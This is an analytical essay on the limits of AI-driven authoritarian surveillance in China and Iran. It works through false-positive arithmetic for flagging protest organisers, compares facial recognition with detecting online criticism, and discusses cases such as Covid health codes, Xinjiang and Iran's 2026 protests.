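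The experiment measured a model's accuracy and did not test whether the model strengthens a government. While most people are too afraid to criticise the government, self-censorship prevents much of the criticism that censors would otherwise have to remove, so a model that misses some criticism may cause few problems. Missed criticism matters more when many people lose their fear at once.

Censors can also block a word without good training data once someone has told them it is sensitive. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user whose private joke to a colleague about Xi and "immortality" was deleted by the app before it arrived. Blank sheets of paper, which protesters held up in 2022, are harder to censor because they contain no words to block.

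### Finding 100 organisers among a million people

Predicting who will cause trouble is difficult even with accurate data, because very few people do. A government therefore has to decide how suspicious someone must look before its system flags them, a choice that Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A lower threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people.

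Imagine a city of a million people, 100 of whom are organising protests. A test correctly flags 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The numbers are

- correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false positives: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

So although the test is 99% accurate, just under 1% of the people it flags (99 of 10,098) are organisers, and the rest are flagged wrongly.

The police can raise the threshold to reduce the number of false positives. The table shows what might happen with the same software:

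| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 99% of organisers and 1% of others) | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Medium (80% and 0.1%) | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| High (50% and 0.01%) | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove this trade-off. That is true of any test that makes mistakes, but better AI can make it much less severe. If a new system flagged 99% of organisers and only 0.01% of everyone else, it would produce 99 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Such a system is possible only if organisers behave differently enough from other people. It couldn't detect someone who hasn't yet thought of organising a protest, and organisers who know which behaviours the police look for can avoid those behaviours.

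The paper's main example of the dilemma is less convincing. During the Covid pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. The codes wrongly confined some people, and anger at the wider restrictions led to protests in November 2022. The government lifted most of the restrictions in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which the authorities tighten control too far and then abruptly loosen it. But the codes were public health measures, not predictions of dissent, and Anastasopoulos and Lian also say that economic and administrative strain contributed to the reversal.

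In Henan province, local officials reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. That was a deliberate abuse, so a more accurate system wouldn't have prevented it.

### Do false positives restrain a ruler?

Whether 9,999 false positives are a problem for a government depends on what it is willing to do to innocent people. If courts can free people wrongly detained and newspapers can report their cases, the errors cause the government legal and political trouble. A government without those constraints may see the list as a success, because it reduces a million suspects to about 10,000 and misses only one organiser. A random selection of 10,098 people would have included about one organiser.

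In Xinjiang, where officials had orders to detain anyone they couldn't clear of suspicion, false positives did not stop the campaign. They may even have made it more frightening, because people couldn't be sure that obedience would protect them.

Mistakes can still harm a government that is willing to accept them. Police who investigate 10,098 people at two hours each need more than 20,000 hours, and the real organisers may escape while the police work through the list. Wrongful detentions also anger relatives and friends. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this anger to build up and threaten the government, but much depends on who is affected by the mistakes. The Xinjiang campaign fell mainly on minorities with little power to resist, whereas the Covid restrictions affected people across China. That may help to explain why the government continued the Xinjiang campaign for years but dropped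 the Covid restrictions soon after large protests.

Governments can also survive when surveillance fails. Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women continued to defy the rules. The cameras also did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people joined protests across the country. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

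Governments need people to carry out repression. Iran's, for example, needed people who were willing to shoot. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* discusses the fear that AI will remove this limit by replacing those people. The Chinese evidence so far shows little sign of this. Police hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, but they still needed staff to act on its results. Law writes that it is unclear whether AI has made public security much cheaper. One estimate put China's spending on "stability maintenance" at about 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than its official military budget.

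### Faces are harder to fake than opinions

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they studied different tasks. *AI-tocracy* is about recognising faces, while Yang's experiment is about recognising criticism. Criticism is easier to hide, because people can praise a leader they hate, whereas attending a protest in person can expose them to facial recognition.

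| Task | How people can avoid detection | How police can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying someone at a protest | Cover their face and leave their phone at home | Compare photographs, phone records and witnesses |
| Finding critical posts | Stay silent or use coded language | Read the post |
| Predicting who will organise a protest | Avoid known warning signs | Wait to see what the person does |

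Facial recognition also makes mistakes, especially when police compare a large crowd with a large database. But police can check a match against other evidence in a way they can't check a prediction, especially once they have detained the person. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this distinction, saying that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects but is far less reliable at picking out unknown threats from a whole population.

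Repression makes posts less informative, but a government can still get more video of faces by installing more cameras, and most people can't cover their faces every day. The authoritarian data problem is therefore a poor reason to expect facial recognition to fail.

Xu and Yang seem to disagree more directly, since Xu assumes surveillance reveals opponents and Yang says opponents hide. Both could be partly right. Organisers have to contact people, meet them and raise money, all of which leave records, while someone who privately dislikes the government doesn't have to do anything that would leave one. Surveillance may therefore help police arrest known activists while leaving leaders badly informed about how many other people share the activists' views.

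Preventing protests could make leaders less well informed. *AI-tocracy* mentions an argument that reports of local unrest are useful to China's central government because they reveal problems that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition deters people from protesting about a corrupt mayor, the mayor's superiors may not hear about the corruption until it is much worse. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

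Public dissent in China has continued to rise as digital control has grown, according to protest counts from the China Dissent Monitor cited by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. This doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because protests might have risen even more without facial recognition. The effect of surveillance may also weaken with time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as people get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying. The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, so they can't show whether the technology still has the same effect.

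Carrozza and colleagues think that AI may do more for governments that are becoming authoritarian than for those that already have strong control. China built its system over decades, with neighbourhood committees and local police stations to support the technology. Other governments can now buy ready-made systems and skip much of that work. But a camera that recognises a protester is of limited use without police to find and intimidate that person. A government without China's network of local officials might therefore gain less from the same software, at least until it builds a similar network.
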